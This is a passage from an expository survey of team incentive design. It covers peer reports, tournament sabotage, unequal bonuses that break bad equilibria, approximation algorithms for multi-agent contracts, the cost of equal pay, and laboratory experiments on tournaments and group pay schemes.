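where c is the cost of effort, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without it. As δ approaches 1, the bonus falls to 3.70, half the joint bonus for a pair with an enforceable side-contract. At δ = 0.9 each agent costs the wholesaler 1.38.

Repetition has the opposite effect under relative pay, where the agents would rather idle together. With the bonus of 8.33 and γ = 0.06, an agent who breaks a pact to idle gets 2 once instead of 1.25, but only 0.5 a period afterwards if both agents then work. The pact holds if δ is at least 0.5. The wholesaler would do better with the collective bonus, which costs 1.61 per agent at δ = 0.9. If she could rule out such pacts, relative pay would be slightly cheaper, at 1.5.

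Similarly, *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* by Arya, Fellingham and Glover shows that weak formal incentives may be enough for a team that repeats a task. These arguments require that colleagues stay together and can see who shirks. Fleckinger and colleagues cite Bentley MacLeod's 1987 argument that collective pay is less effective when workers often change employers, because they have less time to learn what to expect of one another.

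### Reports on colleagues

If the agents see each other's effort, the principal could ask them to report it. Ma (1988) showed that suitable rewards for these reports can, in principle, achieve the first best without leaving the agents any rent.

A simple version works for the two salespeople when their results are independent. After they choose their efforts but before the results are known, each reports whether his colleague worked. A salesperson gets nothing if his colleague reports that he idled. Otherwise, he gets 1.67 if he reported "worked" and his colleague succeeds, or 1 if he reported "idled" and his colleague fails.

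Each agent does best by reporting truthfully on his colleague. If the colleague worked, the report "worked" is worth 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 on average, and "idled" only 0.4. If the colleague idled, "idled" is worth 0.7 and "worked" 0.5. An agent who works therefore expects pay exactly equal to the cost of his effort, and one who idles expects none. The wholesaler pays 1 per agent, less than under any of the other schemes for independent results.

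But the salespeople could agree to idle and vouch for each other. Each would then expect 0.5 for doing nothing, while honest work leaves him with nothing after the cost of his effort. Without an enforceable agreement, each would be tempted to betray the other, because reporting the truth is worth 0.7. A side-contract or a long working relationship can remove this temptation. (There is also an equilibrium in which both idle and truthfully say so, though Ma and later authors devised more elaborate schemes to eliminate bad equilibria.)

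Itoh concludes that if agents can make side-contracts, no scheme of reports improves on letting them cooperate. The wholesaler might as well offer the joint bonus and pay 1.33. Peer reports therefore suit agents who can observe one another but can't make side-contracts. Such agents may be rare among people who work side by side.

### Sabotage and help

An agent in a tournament can improve his chances of winning by producing more or by making his rival produce less. Economists call it sabotage when an agent spends effort or resources to lower a rival's result.

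Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used sabotage to explain why firms might compress pay. If pay depends on comparison, a smaller gap between winners and losers reduces the gain from harming a colleague, so some compression is efficient. This argument does not depend on morale. Personnel managers often say that equal pay prevents disharmony, but it may also disappoint the better workers.

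To see the trade-off, suppose an agent in the earlier tournament, with σ = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, can also lower his rival's output by s at a cost to himself of 2s². A unit of harm improves his chance of winning as much as a unit of effort, so he does some of both. With these costs, he always chooses a quarter as much harm as effort.

Without sabotage, the best prize spread was 3.54. If the principal keeps that spread when agents can sabotage each other, each agent chooses effort e = 1 and harm s = 0.25. The surplus per agent is then 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125, compared with 0.5 without sabotage. Her best spread is now 2.13, which lowers effort to 0.6 and harm to 0.15 and gives a surplus of 0.225. If harm cost agents as little as effort, her best spread would be zero. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009) confirmed in the laboratory that effort and sabotage both increase with the spread.

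A piece rate would give these agents no reason to harm each other, so when the principal can measure individual output, the threat of sabotage is a reason to drop tournaments, not just to shrink their prizes. In contests among three or more people, agents also tend to sabotage the most able, because they are the most likely to keep the others from winning. Able people may then prefer to work elsewhere.

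Collective pay gives agents a reason to help one another, but it exposes each agent to luck in his colleague's job as well as his own. Itoh asked when help is worth paying for from the principal's point of view, given this added risk.

His answer depends on how an agent's disutility rises with effort. If it depends only on the agent's total effort, an hour spent helping is as burdensome as another hour on his own job, and Holmström and Milgrom had found that the principal should then make just one agent responsible for each task. But if the agent's own job is monotonous, he may hardly mind the first hour of something else. His help also lets his colleague work less on the task, which benefits the principal because effort that has become tedious is expensive to induce.

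Suppose a unit of help adds half as much to a colleague's output as a unit of the colleague's own effort, and giving help a costs the agent a²/2, separate from the cost of his own work. As before, r is 2 and luck has variance 1. The best contract rewards an agent for his colleague's output if the correlation between their luck is below 0.375. With no correlation, it pays him 0.33 for each unit of his own output and 0.11 for each unit of his colleague's.

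Above the cut-off, the principal prefers relative pay even though it encourages some sabotage, which this model treats as negative help. With ρ = 0.8, relative pay yields a surplus of 0.195 per agent, compared with 0.167 when pay depends only on the agent's own output. The surplus under relative pay would be 0.291 if agents could neither help nor harm each other, so relative pay loses most of its benefit when they can.

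Itoh found that this kind of cut-off exists more generally. Help is more likely to be worth inducing when the agents are less risk-averse, and when their tasks are similarly costly and similarly easy to measure. He also found that a principal who wants her agents to help each other often wants them to watch each other and coordinate their efforts too, at least if they are similar enough.

### Equilibria the principal does not want

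Like the group penalties for shared output, collective pay can leave everyone idle even if nobody wants to cheat the principal.

Suppose two agents work on one project, and effort costs each of them 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. The efforts are complements, because the second worker adds more than the first. If each agent gets a bonus of 2.5 for success, an agent whose colleague works is just willing to work, since 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 0.4 × 2.5. When both work, the principal pays a total of 4 on average. But an agent whose colleague idles nets 0 by working and 0.5 by idling, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither works.

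Winter (2024), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, sets out a solution he first published in 2004. The principal gives one agent a bonus of 5, which makes him willing to work even if the other idles, because 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 0.2 × 5. She pays a tiny amount more to break such ties. The other agent knows this and is willing to work for a bonus of 2.5. Both agents working is now the only equilibrium, and the expected cost is 6 instead of 4. If the bonuses had to be equal, both would have to be 5, and the expected cost would be 8.

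The principal therefore does best by paying identical agents unequally for identical work. Winter proved that every agent should get a different bonus when there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional agent who works adds more to the chance of success than the last. Tiny differences between agents can also lead to large differences in pay. In one of his examples, three agents have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the best bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2. Winter thinks this may explain hierarchies in organisations where authority plays no role, and large differences in bonuses among senior managers of the same firm.

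Conversely, *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) derives conditions under which unequal agents should get equal pay. Suppose the first agent is more productive, so that the project succeeds with probability 0.5 if he works alone, while the other probabilities stay the same. He then needs a bonus of 1/(0.5 − 0.2) = 3.33 to work whatever his colleague does, and his colleague needs 1/(0.8 − 0.5) = 3.33 to join him. Equal bonuses are therefore the cheapest way to ensure that the only equilibrium is for both agents to work.

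The principal can avoid the extra cost if the agents can talk and coordinate. With identical agents and equal bonuses of 2.5, both prefer the equilibrium in which they work, so they only need to agree to work. Coordination, which was so damaging under relative pay, is useful here.

She can pay less if the agents work in sequence and the second sees what the first did. The second agent still gets a bonus of 2.5, so he works if the first did and idles if not. The first agent therefore chooses between a success probability of 0.8 and one of 0.2, and a bonus of 1.67 is enough to make him work. The expected cost falls to 3.33.

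If the agents work simultaneously and can't coordinate, the principal can save money by keeping pay secret. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020), she draws two consecutive numbers at random from a long list and privately gives one to each agent. An agent with number 1 gets a bonus of 5 and works whatever his colleague does. An agent with number 2 knows that his colleague is equally likely to have 1 or 3, so the chance that his colleague works is at least one half. His effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 if his colleague works and by 0.2 if not, so on average it adds at least 0.3, and a bonus of 3.33 is enough. An agent with number 3 can reason in the same way about a colleague with number 2, and so on up the list.

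Only an agent with the last number, who knows that his colleague's is lower, can be paid as little as 2.5. With a long enough list, almost everyone gets 3.33, and the expected cost is close to 5.33. Halac and colleagues prove that this is the lowest cost at which the principal can guarantee work when bonuses are secret, and that any two identical agents get the same bonus. The saving arises because an agent who expects to work alone needs a very large bonus. Some reassurance that his colleague will work lowers that bonus by more than the same amount of doubt raises his colleague's.

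They suggest that this may help explain why firms discourage employees from discussing their salaries. If agents could show each other their contracts, the principal would have to return to unequal bonuses. Yuan describes the choice as a trilemma between low cost, fairness and transparency. In the example, equal public bonuses cost 8, unequal public ones cost 6, and equal secret ones cost 5.33.

The principal can save money more openly by monitoring the agents more closely. Seeing only the total can be enough when the agents play the equilibrium she wants, but *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2021) shows that monitoring becomes valuable when work must be the only equilibrium. In the model, she divides the agents into groups and observes whether everyone in a group completed their task.

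Suppose four agents each complete their task for certain if they work and half the time if they don't. If the principal observes only whether all four tasks are complete, she needs bonuses of 16, 8, 4 and 2, a total of 30. Observing two pairs separately reduces the total to 12, while observing one agent separately from the other three reduces it only to 16. Halac, Kremer and Winter prove that, in general, it is best to make the groups as equal in size as possible.

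Each group should also mix agents who find effort easy with agents who find it hard, because the principal can then give the large reassuring bonus to a low-cost agent in each group. If effort costs 1 for two of the four agents and 2 for the others, the principal pays 16 in total with mixed pairs and 18 with pairs of the same type.

The principal may not need to monitor anyone herself. In *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, Park and Song (2025) add a bonus for an agent who proves that a colleague idled, payable only if the project succeeds. In the example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, suppose an agent can check on his colleague at a cost of 0.5 and will always find proof if the colleague idled. Paying each agent 2.6 for success, plus a reporting bonus of 17, then makes work by both the only equilibrium. An agent who suspects his colleague of idling has reason to check, and also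 to work, because his work makes the project more likely to succeed and the bonus more likely to be paid. In equilibrium both work, so neither checks and the principal never pays the bonus. Her expected cost is 4.16, compared with 6 under Winter's scheme.

The reporting bonus only works if the agents don't make side-contracts. They could agree that one will idle while the other works, reports him and shares the proceeds. Together they would expect about 7.4 after their costs, compared with 2.2 from honest work. The bonus would therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both idle, but give the agents a much stronger reason to collude.

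## Algorithms for choosing a team and its payments

The principal must often choose whom to hire as well as how to pay them. The two decisions depend on each other, because what she must pay one agent depends on who else is working. With 50 candidates there are about 10¹⁵ possible teams, too many to compare one by one. Since about 2006, computer scientists have studied how close to the best choice an algorithm can get in a reasonable time.

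### The smallest share that makes an agent work

*Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) models a project that is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project succeeds with probability f(S) when the agents in the set S work, and never succeeds if nobody works. Agent i's cost of effort is cᵢ. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so she promises each agent i a share αᵢ of the project's value if it succeeds.

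As with the lone salesperson's bonus, the smallest share that makes agent i work is his cost divided by what his effort adds to the chance of success. If the rest of the team works, this is

αᵢ = cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S without i)).

The principal pays this share to each member of S and nothing to anyone else, so outsiders idle. Her profit is

(1 − sum of the shares) × f(S).

An agent who adds little to the chance of success needs a large share of the reward, because he would otherwise free-ride on his colleagues' work (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*).

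Suppose there are two agents, effort costs each of them 0.05, and either one alone gives the project a 0.3 chance of success. A single agent needs a share of 0.05/0.3 = 0.167, which leaves the principal 0.25. If she hires both, her profit depends on how well they do together:

| Chance of success if both work | What each adds | Share each needs | Profit from hiring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
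| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the second agent raises the chance of success by 0.1 at a cost of 0.05, so the first best would include him. But hiring him triples the share his colleague needs, so the principal does better with one agent. She hires both only if their joint chance of success is above 0.5, whereas the first best requires only that it be above 0.35.

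These shares may also allow an equilibrium in which both agents idle, as in the first row. Winter's unequal bonuses would rule it out, but the algorithms below assume that the agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers.

### How close an algorithm can get

Moshe Babaioff, Michal Feldman and Noam Nisan did the first work on this problem. In their model, each agent has his own task, which is more likely to succeed if he works, and a network of tasks determines whether the project succeeds. As Dütting and colleagues recount, a fast algorithm finds the best contract if every task must succeed. If one success is enough, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Yuval Emek and Feldman showed that an algorithm can still get as close to the optimum as desired. For general networks in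 which each task appears once, the problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

*Multi-Agent Contracts* does not assume a network and allows any f that never falls when another agent works. A full description of f would list a number for every possible team, so the algorithm looks up f(S) for one team S at a time. Some algorithms can also use a harder query, called a demand query, which takes a price for each agent and returns the team with the largest f(S) minus the sum of its members' prices.

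Its main positive result covers submodular functions, for which an agent never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller team within it. In the two-agent case, f is submodular if both together succeed with probability 0.6 or less. Roughly, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess the best team's chance of success, y. The algorithm tries a range of guesses and keeps the best result.
2. Give each agent a price of ½√(cᵢy) and find the team with the largest f(S) minus prices. Each member of this team adds at least his price, since otherwise dropping him would improve the total.
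3. Dismiss members one at a time until the chance of success is a small, fixed fraction of y. Submodularity ensures that dismissals never reduce what the remaining members add.
4. Each remaining member now adds an amount mᵢ of at least √(2cᵢf(S)), so his share, cᵢ/mᵢ, is at most mᵢ/(2f(S)). Under submodularity the amounts mᵢ add up to no more than f(S), so the shares add up to at most one half, and the principal keeps at least half of f(S).
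5. Compare the result with hiring the best single agent, in case one agent matters far more than the rest.

With demand queries, this method guarantees at least 1/258 of the best possible profit, however many agents there are. That is a very weak guarantee for an employer, but later work improved it quickly. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, September 2026) raised it to 1/3.287 with demand queries and 1/6.128 without them. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reached 1/2.311, or 43 percent, without demand queries. This result was obtained with the help of language models, and the paper provides proofs checked in Lean.

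There is not much room left for improvement. Tomer Ezra, Feldman and Maya Schlesinger showed in 2024 that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm without demand queries can guarantee 1/1.42 (about 70 percent) of the best profit. Even with demand queries, no algorithm can guarantee more than some fixed fraction, below 1, of the best profit without making exponentially many queries.

The next table gives the fraction of the best profit that a fast algorithm can guarantee for different kinds of team. An asterisk marks a limit that holds unless P = NP.

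| How the agents' contributions combine | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| They add up (additive) | Any fraction below 100 percent | The exact optimum* |
| Each agent fills at most one job, and the best assignment counts (OXS) | 43 percent | Fractions arbitrarily close to 100 percent* |
| An agent adds no more to a larger team (submodular) | 43 percent | 70 percent without demand queries* |
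| The team follows the best of several plans, and contributions to each plan add up (XOS) | 1/258 with demand queries | Any fixed fraction without them |
| Two groups together never do better than the sum of what each does alone (subadditive) | A fraction proportional to 1/n | Anything that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n |
| An agent adds no less to a larger team (supermodular) | | Any fixed fraction* |

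The second row comes from Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani. When one agent leaves, the others may all change jobs, so his contribution depends on the whole assignment. The problem is easier if the agents fall into groups and only the best few in each group count. The principal then never needs to hire a redundant agent, the contributions of those she hires are additive, and an algorithm can get as close to the optimum as desired.

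Choosing a team is hard in general when agents' efforts are complements, because an agent may add almost nothing until the right colleagues join him, so small teams can be a poor guide to large ones. But this describes the worst cases, and some projects with complementary efforts are easier. When every task must succeed, for example, a fast algorithm finds the exact optimum.

The problem is harder when each agent can choose any subset of several actions, but *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) shows how to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit when the reward function is submodular. Seeing each agent's own result can help the principal. If her reward also has diminishing returns, an algorithm in *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) achieves 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of her reward under the best contract, minus a small additive loss.

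### What equal pay costs the principal

The formula for the smallest share usually gives different agents different pay, but a union agreement or a public pay scale may require an employer to pay everyone she hires the same. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) defines the price of equality as her best profit with unrestricted pay divided by her best profit with equal pay. In the worst case, this ratio grows in proportion to log n / log log n, where n is the number of agents.

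Their example shows how requiring equal pay lowers the principal's profit. Write H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Agent i adds 1/(iH) to the chance of success, at a cost of 1/(2i²H²), so he needs a share of 1/(2iH) to be willing to work. With ten agents, the first needs 17 percent and the last only 1.7 percent. If pay can differ, the principal hires all of them for a total share of one half, the project succeeds for certain, and her profit is 0.5. If pay must be equal, everyone she hires must get as much as the member who needs the largest share. Her profit is then at most 0.34 with ten agents, 0.20 with a thousand, and 0.14 with a million, when she hires only the first eight.

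The loss can't grow faster than this for any submodular or XOS function. The principal can sort the agents by their pay in the best unequal contract and divide them into groups small enough to pay equally. The number of groups is at most proportional to log n / log log n, and the best group alone brings in at least the original reward divided by the number of groups. For subadditive functions the loss can be much larger, growing at least in proportion to √n. For submodular functions, *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) independently found the same lower bound and a slightly weaker upper bound of log n.

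When agents' contributions add up, a fast algorithm finds the best equal-pay contract exactly, although finding the best unrestricted contract is NP-hard. For submodular functions, Feldman and colleagues again guarantee only a fixed fraction of the best equal-pay profit. They also proved two limits for agents who choose among several actions, with or without equal pay. Guaranteeing 70 percent of the best profit is NP-hard even for a simple kind of submodular function, and no fast algorithm guarantees any fixed fraction for XOS functions.

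### Efforts that spill over

In these models, each agent either works or doesn't. If effort can vary, paying one agent more also changes how hard the others work. Colleagues whose work complements his gain more from their own effort, while those whose work can substitute for his have more reason to free-ride.

Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, derive a condition that the best contract must satisfy when only small changes of effort tempt the agents. Three quantities, multiplied together, must give the same number for every agent who receives incentive pay:

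- his productivity, meaning how much a little more of his effort improves the team's performance;
- his centrality, which measures how far his effort encourages others to work, and gives more weight to links with productive colleagues;
- the value to him of a little more money.

If the product were higher for one agent than for another, the principal could gain by moving some pay to the first.

For example, three risk-neutral agents are equally productive on their own and have effort costs of e²/2. Anna's work complements Ben's and Carl's equally, but Ben's and Carl's don't affect each other. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the team's performance, the best contract gives Anna half of the total incentive pay and the other two a quarter each, however strong the complementarities are. Without them, it would make no difference how the total was divided.

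Dasaratha and colleagues find that strengthening an agent's collaborative links can lower his pay, because the principal then rebalances everyone's incentives. They also find that the principal should concentrate pay on the most productive agents when one person's effort easily replaces another's, and pay more equally when the whole team's efforts are strong complements. A rule of equal pay should therefore cost her less in the second case.

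A firm has to measure the spillovers to use the condition. Moderate errors do little harm if the spillovers are moderate or the team is well connected. But if the spillovers are strong and the team nearly splits into separate groups, a small error can make the wrong group look like the better place to spend money.

### When the principal knows more than the agents, or less

A principal may know things about a project that her agents don't, such as how difficult it is. *Transparency in Team Contracts* studies how much profit she loses by telling them everything. If f is submodular whatever the facts turn out to be, she keeps at least three quarters of what she could earn with the best mix of disclosure and secrecy, and no better guarantee is possible. After disclosing the facts, she can avoid paying agents who would contribute little, and leaving them out never increases the shares the other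 agents need.

With complements, the principal can lose all her profit by telling the agents which situation they are in. Dütting and colleagues describe two agents and two equally likely situations. In one, the agents need shares of 1/3 and 2/3, and in the other 0.3 and 0.7, so nothing is left for the principal, and a smaller team brings no profit either. If the agents don't know which situation they are in, shares of 0.316 and 0.683 are enough to make both work, which leaves her a small profit. The total is lower because the required share is the cost divided by the agent's contribution, and when the contribution varies, the share based on its average is smaller than the average of the separate shares.

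More often the principal knows less than the agents, who may have ways of working, or of cheating, that she hasn't thought of. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 how she can protect herself when there is one agent. The lone agent from the start of this section has a cost of 0.05 and a 0.3 chance of success. At a share of 0.167 he is indifferent between working and idling, so a free action that produces almost nothing could tempt him away. If she gives him a share of 0.41, working leaves him with about 0.07 after his cost. He will then switch only to an action that leaves him at least as much, which means one that succeeds at least 18 percent of the time. She is therefore sure of about 0.105 on average, whatever else he can do. This is the best guarantee she can get, but it is less than half of the 0.25 she could earn if she knew all his options.

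When output can take many values, Carroll proved that the principal's best guarantee comes from paying the agent a fixed fraction of the output's value. If pay isn't proportional to value, some unknown action might raise the agent's pay while hurting the principal. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) extended the result to teams of risk-neutral agents who can't be fined.

The first example is a tournament between two agents, who split the bonus if they tie. Suppose each can also claim credit for the other's work at no cost, and the principal doesn't know this is possible. An agent who does so wins the whole bonus if his colleague works normally. If both do it, they tie and produce nothing. Each agent does better by claiming credit whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both claim credit and the principal pays the bonus for no output.

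Dai and Toikka prove that this danger exists whenever a contract can make the agents disagree about which outcome is better. For any such contract, another has at least as good a guarantee and makes the agents' payments rise and fall together in fixed proportions. The best guarantee comes from giving each agent a fixed fraction of the value of the team's output, even if the principal can see who produced what. The same holds for partners who must divide exactly what they produce, although by Holmström's theorem they still cannot reach the first best. Only sufficiently profitable teams have a positive guarantee, because free riding adds to the principal's uncertainty.

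This advice contradicts the informativeness principle, under which the principal should use any result that reveals something about effort. That principle applies when she knows how likely each result is under every possible effort, whereas Dai and Toikka's principal prepares for the worst the agents might be able to do. This caution can reduce her earnings. In a one-agent example from Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, the best linear contract earns her 3 and the best contract of any kind earns her 3.5. With n possible actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. The case for linear team pay is therefore strongest where the work is unfamiliar or changes often.

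### Choosing the number of AI agents

A firm that uses AI agents can often change the size of the team more easily than it could with people. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (December 2025), Ray models a system designer who chooses both the number of agents and their incentives. He assumes that the agents act independently and respond to rewards and penalties. Ray proves that the best team size varies with the conditions of the project but the best incentives do not, so the designer should adapt to a new project by changing the number of agents rather than their incentives.

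The result also holds when the designer puts a supervisory AI agent in charge of the others. If quality varies among both supervisors and workers, matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient.

Team contracts do not generally have constant incentives. In the two-agent example above, when the agents' efforts were close substitutes, hiring the second agent raised the share each one needed from 0.167 to 0.5. Ray's theorems assume that agents respond to incentives as the model describes, and experiments would be needed to establish whether actual AI systems do.

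## Laboratory experiments with people

In most laboratory experiments on incentives, participants choose a number instead of doing actual work. The number, usually between 0 and 100, stands for effort and has a known cost. A computer then adds a random amount for luck and calculates everyone's pay. Because the experimenter sets the costs, the distribution of luck and the pay rule, she knows the exact equilibrium. The instructions usually use "decision number" in place of words such as "effort". Participants repeat the choice for 20 rounds or more, which gives them time to learn, and receive cash in proportion to their points.

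### Tournaments and piece rates

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, compared Lazear and Rosen's two schemes in the laboratory. Average effort was close to the equilibrium under both, but individual efforts varied much more in tournaments. Later experiments have generally found the same.

Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval (2006), in *Effort Self-Selection and the Efficiency of Tournaments*, used instructions close to the 1987 ones. Their 120 students in Lyon played 20 rounds in about an hour and earned €17.40 on average. An effort of e cost e²/150 points, and output was effort plus a random number between −40 and 40. In the tournament, the winner of each pair got 96 points and the loser 45. The piece rate paid 45 points plus 0.52 for each unit of output. A risk-neutral participant should expect about 55 points a round after effort costs under either scheme,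 but has to work harder in the tournament.

The experimenters imposed a scheme on half of the students and let the other half choose one afresh in every round.

| | Equilibrium effort | Average effort, scheme imposed | Variance, scheme imposed | Average effort, scheme chosen | Variance, scheme chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 39 | 46.5 | 369 | 50.5 | 228 |
| Tournament | 48 | 53.3 | 652 | 61.6 | 258 |

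In the imposed tournaments, average effort started above the equilibrium and reached it in the last four rounds. But few people's effort was close to the average. Of the 30 students, nine averaged about 75 and three about 8. Uneven effort is also wasteful, because cost rises with the square of effort. A variance of 652 adds 4.3 points a round to the average cost, which is about 8 percent of what a participant would earn in equilibrium.

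Tournaments may produce more varied behaviour because a contestant has to guess what a rival will do, while someone on a piece rate only has to calculate their own best effort. According to Eriksson and colleagues, earlier experimenters tested this by having people compete against a computer that they knew would always choose the same effort. Participants' effort then varied less. Telling participants what a human rival had chosen in earlier rounds did not reduce the variation.

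### Letting participants choose their scheme

Students who could choose whether to enter the tournament did so about half the time. The variance of effort was 60 percent lower in these tournaments than in those the experimenters imposed. Students who entered by choice put in zero effort in only 7 of 564 cases, compared with 45 of 600 in the imposed tournaments. Students who avoided risk in a separate choice between lotteries also tended to avoid the tournament. Much of the variance in earlier experiments may therefore have come from people who would not have chosen to enter a tournament.

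Average effort was higher under both schemes when participants could choose between them. However, selection explains little of the 11-point gap between the schemes, because the same person's effort was about 12 points higher in rounds when he entered the tournament. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that contestants may work harder because they expect others who chose the tournament to be tough rivals.

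The extra effort raised output but lowered the contestants' earnings. The averages in the table imply that people who chose the tournament earned about 43.5 points a round after costs, compared with 47.2 in the imposed tournament. Those who chose the piece rate earned about 52.7. An employer who pays fixed prizes would welcome the extra work, but in a longer experiment the contestants might have learned to avoid the tournament.

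### Unequal contestants

In theory, incentives are weaker when one contestant is much stronger than the other, and giving the weaker one a head start can restore them. Schotter and Weigelt (1992), in *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action*, tested this with participants who had different costs of effort. They also studied contests whose rules favoured one side, and found that removing the bias, which they compare to an equal opportunity law, raised everyone's effort.

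A head start for people with higher costs, which the paper compares to affirmative action, always benefited them, but its effect on effort depended on the size of their disadvantage. Effort rose when the disadvantage was severe and fell when it was slight. This is roughly what the theory suggests, since a head start can even out a lopsided contest but can also tilt one that was already close.

### Sabotage

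In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of one principal and three agents. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and participants earned €19.40 on average for about two hours. In each round, the principal chose whether to offer 300 or 600 points in total prize money, and how much more the winner would get than each of the two losers. Each agent then chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage his rivals. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit.

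The next table shows how much more effort and sabotage agents chose at each prize spread than under equal pay.

| Prize spread | Extra effort, predicted | Extra effort, observed | Extra sabotage, predicted | Extra sabotage, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, but less steeply than predicted. At the widest spread, an agent put in about 21 more units of effort, yet output per agent rose by only about 5 because sabotage by his two rivals destroyed most of the gain. The principals chose the spreads themselves, so groups with wide and narrow spreads may also have differed in other ways.

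A purely selfish agent on equal pay would neither work nor harm anyone, but in the main version of the experiment, agents on equal pay averaged 24.9 units of effort and 5.7 of sabotage. When the principal offered 600 points instead of 300, agents raised their effort by about 9 units and hardly changed their sabotage. This is understandable, since extra effort both repays the principal and improves the agent's chance of winning, whereas less sabotage would hurt that chance. The higher output was worth about 71 points a round to the principal, less than the 90 points the higher prizes cost her.

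Other versions changed the wording or the rules:

- Describing the situation as a job, and the harmful choice as "sabotage", lowered average sabotage from 9.5 to 7.1 and left effort almost unchanged.
- Letting the principal and agents exchange text messages lowered sabotage to 4.4 and raised effort from 34.3 to 43.6. Output per agent more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7.
- When sabotage was impossible, principals set unequal prizes in about 85 percent of rounds, compared with 59 percent in the main version.

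The last result supports Lazear's argument that employers compress pay when workers can harm each other. In groups that could talk, principals compressed pay further, choosing equal pay in 60 percent of rounds, usually with the larger prize fund. But the effect of messages on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, which suggests that cooperation depended on expecting to work together again.

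Expecting sabotage can also discourage effort. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm in which people did a real task and could affect how their rivals' work was measured. Participants who expected their rivals to treat them unfairly had less reason to work.

### Sharing, targets and competing teams

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) compared several ways of paying a team. They recruited 408 students at New York University, who played 25 rounds under one scheme and then 25 under another. A session lasted about 80 minutes and paid $14 to $15 on average. Except under monitoring, participants worked in fixed, anonymous groups of six and saw only the group's output.

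An effort of e cost e²/100 francs, and each unit of output was worth 1.5 francs. The group's output also included a random amount between −40 and 40. In the first best, everyone chooses an effort of 75, so the group produces 450 on average.

| Scheme | Rule | Predicted effort |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Each worker gets a sixth of the group's revenue | 12.5 |
| High group target | Workers share the revenue if output reaches 450, and otherwise get about 1 franc each | 75 |
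| Profit sharing | Workers share the revenue if output reaches 75, and otherwise get nothing | 19.1 |
| Gainsharing | As for profit sharing, but the target is the group's own past output | No prediction |
| Competing teams | Two groups share their own revenues, and each member of the losing group pays 60 francs to the winning group | 75 |
| Frequent monitoring | A worker gets 112.5 francs, but only 18.75 if a check finds effort below 75; the chance of a check is 0.7 | 75 |
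| Rare monitoring | The same, but the chance of a check is 0.3 | 0 |

(The prediction for competing teams appears to be too low. Nalbantian and Schotter's formula gives 87.5 with these numbers, since a worker gains both a better chance of winning and a sixth of the revenue he adds.)

Under revenue sharing, average effort fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the twenty-fifth. Holmström's prediction of free riding therefore held fairly well, although people moved toward it gradually. Behavior is similar in experiments on voluntary contributions to a public good, where people typically start at about half of the best level for the group and then give less and less.

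The high group target is a version of Holmström's group penalty, and it did not work nearly as well as the theory allows. Effort was often fairly high at first but collapsed after groups missed the target several times. Making the target easier, or removing luck, did not change the comparison with competing teams.

The equilibrium in which all six choose 75 is fragile. Luck makes the group miss its target half the time, so each worker expects only about 3 francs after costs. If one colleague drops to 65, the chance of success falls to 37.5 percent and a worker who still chooses 75 expects to lose 12 francs. He could get about 1 franc for certain by doing nothing. Everyone idling is also an equilibrium, as with the ten agents earlier.

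Competing teams produced more on average than any scheme with a target, and their output varied less from group to group than output under the high target or gainsharing. Among groups that had started with revenue sharing, workers in competing teams finished about 25 points higher than workers with the high target, after allowing for their earlier effort. But competition did not bring anyone close to the first best. In the last five rounds, no group scheme averaged more than about 50 per worker, or about 37 if the group had started with revenue sharing.

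Holmström's view that competition is useful only for the information it provides does not easily explain this success. The two teams were not exposed to any common luck, so comparing them revealed nothing about anyone's effort. Competition probably helped because workers lost less when a teammate slacked. If everyone chooses 75 and one teammate then drops to 65, a worker's expected earnings fall from about 56 francs to 40, which still leaves him well ahead. Competition also rules out an equilibrium in which everyone idles, because a little effort from one person would then give his team a better chance of winning.

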